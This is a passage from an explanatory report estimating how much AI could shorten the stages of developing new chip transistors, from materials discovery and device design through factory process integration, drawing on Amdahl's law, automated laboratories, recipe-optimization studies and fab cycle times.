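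Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to gain this ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Those results come from AI research, where experiments are computations, so they do not show how well AI would choose the next experiment for a chip factory.

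In the discussion below the article, Newman agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mostly on a misunderstanding. The forecasters meant their "superhuman AI researcher" to be good at everything involved in improving AI, so no slow human activity would be left to slow it down. The disagreement then shifted to how soon such an AI would exist.

That answer works less well for hardware, because even an AI that is better than people at every mental task has to wait for wafers to be made. AI 2027 concentrates on software, partly because improved hardware designs take substantial time to produce at scale. Chan and colleagues also concentrate on software, because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

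#### If AI is best at what slows people most

The 18-year example assumed that AI speeds up three fairly short stages, but AI could instead be best at the work that takes people longest. If it made discovery and process integration ten times faster and nothing else, the path would shrink from 18 years to 9.9, a speedup of 1.82. That is a larger speedup than making the three short stages instant would give.

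Amdahl's law allows for this, since any stage can have any speedup. But these two stages make up half of the old path, so even doing both instantly could at most double the overall speed. How much AI can shorten them also depends on why they take so long. The gain could be very large if engineers are stuck on a problem that AI can solve, but AI would help less if they are waiting for materials to grow or devices to age, unless it makes some of those experiments unnecessary.

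#### If cheap thinking changes the work

Gustafson raised a different objection. At Sandia National Laboratories, a computer with 1,024 processors ran three scientific programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to happen in sequence. By Amdahl's formula, the speedup should have been between about 110 and 200, but Sandia reported speedups of more than 1,000.

The difference came from the size of the problems. People who get a more powerful computer usually add detail to their calculations until a run takes about as long as they are willing to wait, and many processors can share most of the added work. Gustafson therefore compared the time the large machine took with the time a single processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem.

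Chip engineers with cheap AI would probably change their work in a similar way. They might simulate 10,000 versions of a device instead of ten. Gustafson's speedup would include all of this extra work, but the device might not be finished any sooner. It might be a better device, which is valuable in itself. The simulations would save time only if they were accurate enough to replace some physical experiments. The formula for learning rounds already includes that gain through r.

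Extra work can also be worth little. METR considered the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times faster at writing code that they would never have written without it, and that this code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Similarly, AI could let researchers simulate many more device designs without finding more good ones to send to the factory. A forecaster who measured output by the number of designs considered would then greatly overestimate the speedup.

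### Many researchers at once

AI could also add researchers instead of making each one faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They also note that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, and that the most valuable work may be hard to divide.

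Trammell (2026) develops this second point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that builds a second factory identical to its first can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the same idea. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

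Most models of automated research ignore this limit. They allow for diminishing returns, so that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell adds a second input called parallelization technology, which means the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research, carry it out together and combine the results. The scarcer of the two sets the limit:

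effective research effort = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that can work usefully in parallel)

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so it would count as parallelization technology.

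The long-run result depends on how quickly this technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models still hold, and automated research can lead to ever faster progress.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, only more slowly.
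- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

These cases describe progress over many generations of technology. For a single device, the limits in place during the project matter more. Suppose a research line can process 20 experiments in each three-month round. A thousand AI researchers might propose a thousand experiments, but the line would run only 20. The researchers could help by choosing the best 20, or by building a simulator that made some of the rounds unnecessary. Adding another thousand researchers would do little unless the laboratory also bought more equipment.

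Adding equipment also has limits, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell calls this serial depth, and it is why the number of rounds cannot always fall to one.

Trammell thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion despite the limit. In the past, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. This could bring a large one-time gain. AI systems could become smarter as well as more numerous, and smarter researchers may need fewer rounds.

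Nobody yet knows how tight the limit is, even for software. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. For chips, a similar experiment would also have to vary the amount of laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back even AI research. The most important slow process in AI research seems to be training a new model, which can take three months or more, about as long as an average wafer spends in the factory.

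### How a production function differs from a schedule

Economists usually describe research with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. If the inputs are complementary, a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. This is similar to Amdahl's law, but the two can give quite different numbers.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as a large set of complementary tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Machines and other non-labor inputs account for about a third of research spending in the United States. In one version of the model, if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If those tasks instead took up a third of the time in a schedule, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.5 times.

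The additional gain comes from reallocating money. In Jones's model, infinitely productive machines cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend what it saves on the remaining human tasks. Removing the machine tasks as a constraint gives a factor of 1.5, and reallocating the money gives another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. In the extreme case where doing more of one task cannot make up for any shortage of another, the model also gives a total of 1.5.

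A project manager cannot always move savings in this way. Money left over from circuit design might pay for more test equipment, but it cannot shorten a six-month lifetime test to three months. A stage's share of spending can also differ from its share of time, since a long test may cost little and still delay the whole chip.

The limit in such models depends strongly on how easily one input can replace another. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considered unlimited AI researchers working with a fixed supply of computing power. Economists' estimates of this replaceability in other industries imply a maximum speedup of between about 2 and 100. Davidson expects the limit for AI research to be toward the high end of that range or above it, partly because researchers can run smaller experiments and make each one more efficient. He expects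 much smaller gains from optimizing every step in a washing machine factory. Process integration resembles both in part, since engineers can simulate some of the work but must do the rest on real wafers.

Jones's model gives a similarly wide range of results when AI takes over human tasks as well. For the same spending, infinitely capable AI could make progress up to 225 times faster if it did 90% of the tasks that human researchers now do, but at most 4 times faster if it did 25% of them. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and possibly modest gains in fields where experiments make up much of the work.

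A production function estimates how fast a whole field progresses for a given amount of spending, but it doesn't include which tasks have to wait for others. The date when a particular device reaches data centers depends on that order, so a schedule is better for estimating it. Each schedule here covers one device and assumes that the device succeeds and that the AI's abilities stay the same throughout the project.

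## Discovery and device design

Discovery and device design take eight of the 16 years in the middle estimates, four times as long as circuit design. AI can propose materials and analyze results much faster than people can, but both stages also depend on furnaces, microscopes and deposition tools, which lay down thin layers of material.

| Stage | Part | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Proposing a material or effect | Theory, reading, calculation | Computer time |
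| Discovery | Making it | Writing and revising the recipe | Furnaces and deposition tools |
| Discovery | Measuring it | Interpreting images and x-ray patterns | Microscopes and x-ray instruments |
| Discovery | Showing a working device | Choosing contacts and a simple layout, explaining the results | Patterning, adding metal, electrical tests |
| Device design | Simulation | Building the model, judging its results | Computer time |
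| Device design | Choice of geometry | Comparing shapes, sizes and materials | Very little |
| Device design | Repeated fabrication | Finding causes, planning the next batch | Every step of making and testing the batch |

End-to-end time is measured from the first working device, so proposing a new material sooner starts the path earlier but does not shorten it. Material proposals still matter after that point because a working device often needs a better material to go with it, as Intel found with the high-k gate.

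### Predicting stable materials

A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The set of lowest-energy compounds is called the convex hull. To test a candidate, researchers usually calculate its energy with density functional theory, a standard way of approximating how electrons behave. This is too slow for many millions of candidates, so researchers use a neural network trained on earlier results to estimate the energies almost instantly, then run the full calculation only on the most promising candidates. They add the new results to the training data, which improves the network's later estimates.

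Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, used this method and created many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) credits it with more than 2.2 million new stable materials, but most of those were stable only in comparison with previously known compounds. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, gives 381,000 as the number that remained stable when GNoME's other discoveries were included in the comparison.

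Even these materials are stable only according to one approximation. GNoME's developers repeated the calculation for some of them with a newer approximation. Aduru analyzed 139,541 of the repeated calculations and found that about 13% of the materials were no longer stable. The rate was 4% for one group of four-metal compounds and 31% for a group of oxides containing metals such as iron or copper. Comparing the materials with a larger set of competing compounds raised the overall rate to about 26%, though that set may mix results from different methods. The newer approximation has errors too, so a changed result does not prove that the first was wrong. But the changes mean a laboratory choosing what to make should trust some predictions much less than others.

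Rechecking every material would be expensive, but AI can help choose which ones to recheck. Aduru considered a laboratory that could recheck only a fifth of the materials. Choosing those closest to the edge of stability would find 40.4% of the disagreements, and also considering their chemical composition would raise that to 45.8%.

Most of the predictions are chemically unfamiliar. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME materials with compounds that experimenters had recorded since 1980. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in those records. The 5,000 were a curated selection, so the full collection may differ. A search for materials is supposed to find new combinations, but chemists have few existing recipes to adapt for making them.

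Few of the predicted materials have been made yet. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found that experimenters had recently made 17 of the 554,054 structures in a later GNoME release. This is weak evidence about how many could be made, since nobody has tried to make most of them. The paper's model rated 347,833 of the 554,054 structures, or 63%, as possible to make in a laboratory.

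### Robotic laboratories

An autonomous laboratory connects robots, instruments and software so that each result can determine the next experiment without a person stepping in. At A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with x-rays. The pattern of scattered x-rays gives evidence of how the product's atoms are arranged. If the laboratory has made the wrong compound, the software can propose another recipe.

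*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) introduced A-Lab, which reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other researchers questioned whether the x-ray data proved that A-Lab had made those compounds, and whether the compounds were new.

A crystal in which two metals alternate in a regular order can give nearly the same X-ray pattern as one in which they mix at random. Software checking for the ordered crystal may therefore report success when the furnace has produced the disordered one, which may already be a known material.

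The team eventually issued a correction. According to *Author correction*, Briefly's summary of it, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The team also clarified that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

Making 36 compounds in 17 days, or one every 11 hours, is still very fast. But it took more than two years to settle what the laboratory had made. The checking was not automated, and a device project cannot safely rely on a material until it has been correctly identified.

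A-Lab now completes experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Its robots work through the night, but the lab stops and alerts a graduate student when a rack jams or a powder runs out. The 100-fold figure measures how fast the lab runs experiments, not how fast it finds useful materials. If such experiments took up half the time spent on discovery, running them 100 times faster would make discovery only about twice as fast.

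A-Lab also makes powders, whereas a transistor usually needs a thin film on a wafer. *Qumus* (2026) described a robotic laboratory that produces flakes of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, on request. Its AI agents plan the work, peel thin layers from a larger crystal and search them for a suitable piece. People supply only raw materials and electricity. A flake is enough for a first laboratory device, but a factory needs a uniform film across the whole wafer. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) comes closer to that goal with software that monitors a crystalline film as it grows.

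### Writing recipes and choosing experiments

Films of MoS2, the channel material in the earlier transistor example, are often made by chemical vapor deposition, in which vapors react on a hot surface and leave a solid layer. Temperature, reaction time and starting chemicals affect the result. *Material Synthesis 2025 (MatSyn25) Dataset for 2D Materials* (2025) describes finding a reliable recipe for a newly designed material as complex. To help train AI for this task, the project extracted 163,240 pieces of information about material recipes from 85,160 papers.

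Google DeepMind tested its Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticize research ideas, on real deposition equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adapted recipes to a particular laboratory's conditions in minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of MoS2 and two related semiconductors, MoSe2 and WS2, on the first attempt.

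All three materials are well studied and have many published recipes. The time saved depends on how many attempts a skilled researcher would have needed, which we can't tell from one success with each material. If researchers usually needed ten attempts, avoiding nine growth runs would save much more time than writing the recipe faster.

An MXene, one of a family of layered compounds that usually combine a metal with carbon or nitrogen, was harder for Co-Scientist. The aim was to find a safer alternative to a production method that uses hazardous chemicals. TechFeed, a technology news service, reports that people led the materials work and that the new recipe took 25 rounds of human feedback. The reactor produced a layered material similar to the target, but the researchers need more experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

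Such difficulties probably arise partly because papers leave out much of what experimenters know. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that AI models have plenty of written knowledge but lack the practical skill that scientists gain through years of failed attempts. A recipe may give a furnace temperature without mentioning that the furnace's sensor reads too low. An AI can learn such details from a laboratory's own records, but only after the laboratory has run some experiments.

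AI can also choose the next experiment. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried recipe and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Software then selects recipes that look promising or would improve the model most, and updates the model with the results. CRESt, a robotic laboratory at MIT, combines experimental results with published research and advice from people. MIT News reports that CRESt explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests, which led to a fuel-cell catalyst with record power density.

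Catalysts suit this approach because a short test gives a number that software can try to improve. A transistor experiment takes many manufacturing steps, and a poor result can come from any of them, so the model gets fewer results, and each is harder to interpret.

### From a thousand materials to one device

Suppose AI proposes a thousand stable materials for a transistor channel. Aduru cites an estimate that metals make up more than 60% of GNoME's collection. At that share, fewer than 400 candidates would remain, because a gate cannot turn off the current in an ordinary metal. If a laboratory could make 63% of those, about 250 would be left. Each would still have to work with metal contacts, have few enough defects, behave consistently and survive the rest of the manufacturing process.

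An excellent material can still make a poor device because of its contacts. Current has to pass from a metal into the channel, and the boundary between them can resist it more than the channel does. A calculation for a perfect crystal leaves out the metal, the shape of the contact and any damage or contamination at the boundary, all of which affect this resistance.

A perfect crystal also has no defects. Researchers working on atomically thin semiconductors are trying to reduce defects from about 10 trillion per square centimeter to 100 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. At the higher density, a transistor channel 10 nanometers long and wide would contain ten defects on average. The lower density would leave an average of one defect for every ten transistors. A chip with ten billion transistors would still contain about a billion defects, so the device would have to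 tolerate them.

Variability matters because a chip depends on its worst transistors as well as its average ones. If switching voltages follow a bell curve, about 20 transistors in ten billion lie more than six standard deviations from the average. Engineers have to make and measure many devices to learn the spread, and predictions about the pure material cannot replace those measurements.

Incompatibility with silicon rules out other candidates. Growing a material on top of a chip's finished wiring requires temperatures below about 400 °C, and AIP lists low-temperature growth among the goals researchers have yet to reach. The growth method may also be unsuitable. Kalanyan, Kimes and colleagues explain that laboratories have mostly grown such films by heating solid ingredients until they turn to vapor, which gives little control over how much material arrives. They built a process that uses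 pulses of vapor instead and grew MoS2 films from one layer to 25 nanometers thick. A material can therefore need a new growth process even after the first one has produced a working device.

Nobody knows what share of materials would meet each of these four requirements. If one in five met each requirement, and the requirements were independent, 250 candidates would yield 0.4 usable devices on average. Finding candidates faster would also have done little for carbon nanotube transistors, because chip makers still cannot place the tubes well enough for mass production.

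AI could still help by testing for these requirements earlier. If software estimated contact resistance and growth temperature before anyone made a sample, researchers could drop many candidates without spending months on them. This would probably save more time than adding another thousand materials to the list.

### Choosing a shape and building it

Device design begins with simulations of how current flows through versions of the device that differ in channel length, insulator thickness, contact metal and number of stacked sheets. AI can speed this up by learning to imitate the simulator. Suppose a detailed simulation takes six hours and a team has 50 computers. Simulating 100,000 designs would take about 500 days. The team could instead simulate 500 designs in two and a half days, train a neural network on the results and use it to estimate the rest in minutes. Engineers would then run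 the full simulation on the best few.

AI agents can also set up simulations, fix failed runs and sort the results. In *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026), Argonne National Laboratory described a system that runs complex materials simulations from start to finish. These simulations follow the movement of atoms rather than the performance of a whole transistor, but device engineers also spend time on these tasks.

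An AI model that approximates a device simulator is only as good as the simulator it copies. Engineers have decades of measurements to correct their simulators for silicon, but for a new material they may not know the contact resistance or how defects trap charge. An AI could search 100,000 designs perfectly and still choose one that works only in the simulation. Engineers therefore need the first few batches of real devices largely to correct the simulator.

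For each batch, engineers must deposit and pattern the layers, add contacts and measure enough devices to distinguish a real improvement from chance. A small research sample can be quicker to make than a production wafer, but a realistic design with stacked channels needs many of the same steps. AI can reduce the number of batches needed if it explains failures well. For example, a team that correctly traces high resistance to the contacts does not need to make a batch to test a different channel.

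Physical work can also become faster. In January 2026 a team led from Nanjing University published a way to speed up the chemical reactions that form MoS2 films, according to *Xinran Wang and Taotao Li's team publishes their findings in Science*. But shortening growth time requires new chemistry or equipment, and a faster recipe has to produce films that are at least as good.

### How much AI could shorten the two stages

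The estimates below start from the middle durations of five years for discovery, split into 20 rounds of three months, and three years for device design, split into six rounds of six months. Each device design round allows about three months to make a batch, similar to the average time a wafer spends in a factory, and another month to measure it.

| Case | Rounds | Thinking per round (months) | Physical work per round (months) | Total (months) | Stage speedup |
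|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, without AI | 20 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| Discovery, low | 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Discovery, middle | 12 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 2.9 |
| Discovery, high | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Device design, without AI | 6 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| Device design, low | 6 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Device design, middle | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Device design, high | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 3 |

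The rounded speedups are 1.5 (low), 3 (middle) and 5 (high) for discovery, and 1.2, 2 and 3 for device design. With the middle values, the two stages together would take a little over three years instead of eight.

Thinking takes a third of the original time in both stages, so even instant thinking would make each stage only 1.5 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from fewer rounds or faster physical work. Discovery gets the larger speedup because it uses smaller samples and simpler equipment, which robots can handle more easily. The high value for discovery assumes that robots can handle thin films and simple devices about as well as A-Lab handles powders.

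These ranges are far below A-Lab's factor of 100 but in line with what its operators hope to achieve overall. Michael Witherell, who directs the national laboratory that runs A-Lab with the university, told Scientific American that the job was to show that AI can double the pace of science. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences argued in the same magazine that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than the number of experiments. If that also holds for new devices, better ideas could remove more rounds than the middle case assumes.

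The best evidence is for separate parts of discovery. Researchers have measured how often two methods disagree about stability, how many compounds A-Lab made in 17 days and how many attempts three semiconductor films needed. As for the speed of thinking, Co-Scientist produced recipes in minutes, and R&D World reported that it can cut early hypothesis generation from weeks to days in some cases. None of these experiments compared a whole device project with and without AI, so the number of rounds saved in discovery and the share of time spent thinking are matters of judgment.

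For device design, all three speedups are judgments. The time a wafer spends in the factory gives some basis for the length of a round, but the reduction from six rounds to four depends on how well AI can learn from a few batches of an unfamiliar device. If its models transfer poorly from silicon, the low speedup is more likely. A device that differs only slightly from existing transistors could come closer to the high speedup, because engineers would already have good models and useful measurements.

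## Process integration

Device design ends with a transistor that works well in small batches. Process integration has to make the same transistor work everywhere on a 300-millimeter wafer, as part of a sequence that can have 1,000 steps or more. The middle estimate for this stage is three years, and engineers spend most of that time waiting for wafers. AI would therefore save time mainly by reducing the number of wafer runs needed.

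### Why a working transistor can fail in a factory

A factory would make an MoS2 transistor very differently from a laboratory. In *Integration and electrical evaluation of WS2 and MoS2 fets*, Schram, Smets and colleagues (2026) explain that most researchers still peel flakes from a crystal or grow small films, move them by hand and draw the pattern with an electron beam. These methods are quick and flexible but hard to apply to full-size wafers.

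Heat is one obstacle. *LAB-to-FAB Transition of 2D FETs* puts the limit for a silicon manufacturing process at 450 °C, while some of the best films grow at up to 1,000 °C. imec grows the film on a separate surface and then moves it to the wafer, which needs only about 300 °C, but warns that the extra steps may raise costs and reduce yield. Intel instead chose starting chemicals that let the film grow directly on the wafer at 300–400 °C.

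Contamination is another obstacle to adding a new material to a factory's process. A factory uses the same machines for many kinds of wafers, and traces of metal from one wafer can spoil the transistors on the next. Engineers therefore have to show that they can contain a new material before it goes into a shared machine, a step that a laboratory with its own small furnace can skip.

Later steps can also damage the channel. An etch that goes one nanometer too deep leaves most of a silicon ribbon intact but completely removes a single layer of MoS2, which is less than a nanometer thick. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300 mm fab-compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts* describes how Intel and imec covered the channel with three protective oxide layers, then opened holes for the contacts with an etch that removes oxide but not the channel. This protection adds steps that have to be compatible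 with everything else on the wafer.

Even a recipe that avoids all this damage may work in the middle of the wafer but fail near the edge, where temperature and gas flow differ slightly. *Chips in the Flatland* proposes that new transistors with gates shorter than 10 nanometers should match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures. One measure is the variation across a sample of, say, 100 or more devices. No published work has passed this test, and the best results at that gate length come from single transistors.

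Engineers also need a recipe that tolerates small errors. Shang-Yi Chiang, who led research and development at the chip manufacturer TSMC, recalled that when he arrived in 1997, one of its transistor designers would pick settings that met every requirement without checking the settings around them (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang*, 2022). Slight deviations happen all the time in a factory, so a recipe is useless there if one of them ruins the transistor.

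### A learning round in the factory

Suppose the MoS2 transistors have too much resistance at their contacts, and engineers suspect the etch that opens the contact holes. They simulate the etch and choose a few settings to try. To save time, they first run a short loop, in which wafers go through only the steps needed to test this: growing the film, covering it, etching the holes and adding metal. They then measure the resistance and look at cross-sections under an electron microscope. If the results are poor, they can try again within weeks.

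Short loops are an established method. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes how engineers used them to find and remove defects in the gates, contacts, wiring and the insulation between transistors.

The best settings then go into a full run, which includes every step. This is necessary because a contact that looked good in the short loop may get worse when later steps heat it again. Wafers travel through the factory in lots, usually of 25, and engineers can vary the settings between wafers in the same lot. At the end of the run, they measure transistors across each wafer, work out what caused the differences and plan the next round.

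Chip makers often measure the time for a full run in days per mask layer, meaning one printed pattern and the steps that go with it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reports that an average factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best need 0.8. It gave a forecast of 80 to 85 layers for a 7-nanometer process. At 80 layers, a run would take 80 to 120 days in an average factory and 64 days in one of the best.

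The Japanese chip maker Rapidus gives 120 days as the typical cycle time for a 2-nanometer process, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). In a workshop abstract, Ishimaru of Rapidus put the time for an advanced wafer at nearly six months. Rapidus plans to compete on speed, so it has a reason to make the usual wait look long, but 120 days is within the 14 to 20 weeks that Wang cites.

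Most of this time is waiting between steps. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a factory that has 12,000 lots in progress and finishes 4,000 a month, so each lot takes three months. Queues get longer as the machines get busier.

Fewer figures are available for the number of rounds. Chiang estimated that TSMC needed about six, plus short loops, to develop a generation of its manufacturing process. TSMC took one to one and a half years per generation, or two to three months per round, while competitors at the time took two years per generation. Chiang attributed the difference to TSMC's engineers working three shifts, which kept their experimental wafers moving at night.

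With today's longer runs, six rounds take much more time. Suppose each round needs one month of thinking, one month for short loops and measurements, and four months for the full run:

6 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 36 months

This equals the middle estimate of three years, but the match is partly luck. The two one-month figures are judgments, and Chiang's six rounds were for well-understood silicon transistors. A new channel material could need more rounds. The calculation still shows how little of the time depends on thinking. If AI made all the thinking instant and changed nothing else, the stage would take 30 months, a speedup of only 1.2 times.

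### The Lam Research contest

The equipment maker Lam Research compared engineers with algorithms in a game described in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). Players had to find an etching recipe, the machine settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape into a film of silicon dioxide. They tested their recipes on a simulator calibrated with real data instead of on wafers.

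Players submitted recipes in batches and received measurements and a picture of each hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Players tried to reach the target at the lowest cost. A randomly chosen recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best engineer needed $105,000, and the senior engineers generally spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. All six made quick progress at first, then slowed as they struggled to meet every target at once.

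The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose each experiment. They started with no information about etching, and each ran 100 times. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other attempts continue until it reached the target, at a cost of $739,000.

Kanarik and colleagues then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search, and let them choose every recipe from then on. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half what the engineer had needed alone. Algorithms that took over too early had too little guidance and usually did worse than the engineer, while a late handover meant the engineer had already spent too much on fine-tuning, which the algorithms did better.

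The cheaper method costs half as much, but it would finish hardly any sooner in a factory where each batch means another wait, because it uses almost as many batches. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, and at that size $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch. If the engineer spent $20,000 of the $52,000 total on four batches before the handover, the remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 more, for a total of 20.

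The game also covered a single step, without the noise and drift of real machines. Its results support the idea that AI can find a recipe with fewer experiments, but we can't use them to estimate how many full runs a new transistor would need.

### What newer work has added

Later systems have overcome some of the algorithms' disadvantages. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes an algorithm that searched for laser settings to cut wafers into chips. It proposed three recipes at a time and reused what its models had learned from plain silicon when it moved on to production wafers, which have several extra layers.

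Language models can also use existing process knowledge to guide the search. Light distorts the patterns that it prints on a wafer, so engineers write recipes that tell software how to correct each mask in advance. *VPEvolve* (2026) gave a language model the process manuals and access to commercial correction software. The model examined the layout around each error, changed the recipe, ran the software again and kept notes on which changes worked under which conditions. On both layers tested, its largest error was smaller than that of any of the seven comparison methods. These trials ran in software, so they did not have to wait for wafers, but engineers would still have to print the pattern to check the result.

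AI recipe tuning is also used in production. The Shanghai city government's *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese equipment maker AMEC that now runs on dozens of production lines. The system predicts the result of an etching recipe, searches for better settings and corrects its model after each batch of wafers. Uniformity improved by more than 50% on average, and the number of wafers that needed rework because of poor control fell by 30–50%.

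AMEC's system has also cut optimization from weeks or months to seconds, but the seconds cover only the search through a model. Someone still has to run wafers to confirm the recipe. The system adjusts machines whose process already works, so it doesn't have to determine, for example, whether a new channel can survive the etch.

In the most relevant study for a new device, *Process-Technology Co-optimization for 2D-FETs* (2026), Yang, Shah and colleagues collected thousands of switching curves from transistors with atomically thin channels and compared recipes for making the gate and its insulator. A statistical model ranked the recipes and predicted how untried ones would perform, and new experiments agreed closely with the predictions. The method can reduce the number of experiments needed to improve a gate. It would be less reliable for an entirely different gate, because the untried recipes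 lay within the range the team had already explored.

#### Virtual fabrication

Recipe search usually covers one or a few steps, while virtual fabrication simulates the whole sequence. The software adds, patterns and etches each layer in a three-dimensional model of the chip, then estimates the electrical behavior of the finished structure. Engineers can vary one step slightly and see the effect 50 steps later.

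In an article for SEMI, David Fried of Lam Research says that engineers can use software to run the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months, and that this brings a new process to market months earlier. Lam sells such software, and Fried doesn't compare projects with and without it. Even so, cutting months from a three-year stage would be a substantial reduction.

More recently, Lam Research has combined virtual fabrication with machine learning. Its *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes how a calibrated model of a memory chip can help find the causes of recurring faults with fewer experimental wafers.

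For a new material, as in device design, the first runs would mostly calibrate the software, so most of the savings would come in later rounds.

### Device models and the process design kit

To create the process design kit, engineers make test transistors in many sizes and measure their current at different voltages and temperatures. They then fit a compact model, a set of formulas that reproduces these measurements and is simple enough for a circuit simulator to use on large circuits. The kit also contains the expected variation between transistors, the electrical properties of the wires, and the layout rules, such as the smallest gap the factory can reliably print between two wires.

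Without compact models, a designer can't tell whether a signal will arrive in time or how much power a circuit will use. *Chips in the Flatland* identifies the lack of mature compact models as a major gap between research on the new channel materials and actual chips. Most existing models leave out quantum effects that can matter at gate lengths below 10 nanometers. Some researchers now use machine learning to fit models directly to measured or simulated data.

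This could shorten the time between measuring a transistor and giving designers a usable model. But the measurements still have to come from wafers that have gone through the process. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that Rapidus could not get the data for a design kit by testing machines individually and had to move wafers from one machine to the next. Any later change to the process can also make the model out of date.

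A provisional kit, based on projected performance, is good enough to choose the chip's overall structure, lay out trial circuits and estimate size and power. The final timing checks have to wait, because a slightly weaker transistor can make a circuit too slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, early customers received Rapidus's kit in the first quarter of 2026, and mass production was planned for the second half of fiscal 2027. Designers therefore had at least a year and a half to work in parallel with the process engineers.

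### How much of the wait is avoidable

Factories could move experimental wafers much faster than they usually do. Rapidus promises 15 days for urgent lots. In 2025 it had test results from its first gate-all-around transistors 12 days after the first lot entered the line, according to Converge Digest (2025). If each full run took half a month instead of four months, six rounds would take 15 months instead of 36.

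None of this requires AI, so it should not count toward AI's speedup, but it would make AI more useful. With such short runs, thinking would take up 40% of each round, so making it instant would speed up the stage by a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.2.

Giving experiments priority may also reduce production less than factory managers fear. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) studied an Intel factory that developed new processes and made chips for sale on the same machines. In a simulation of the factory's printing machines, the priority given to experimental lots had a large effect on how long those lots waited but little effect on production. Rastogi also found that setting up an experiment, even for a small change, involved a lot of communication and many signatures. AI could probably do much of that paperwork.

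But priority helps only while most lots don't have it, and extra experiments proposed by AI would compete for the same few machines. Rapidus wants to avoid some waiting by processing every wafer individually instead of in groups, but *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* (Tom's Hardware) notes that this lowers the output of some machines and requires more expensive equipment.

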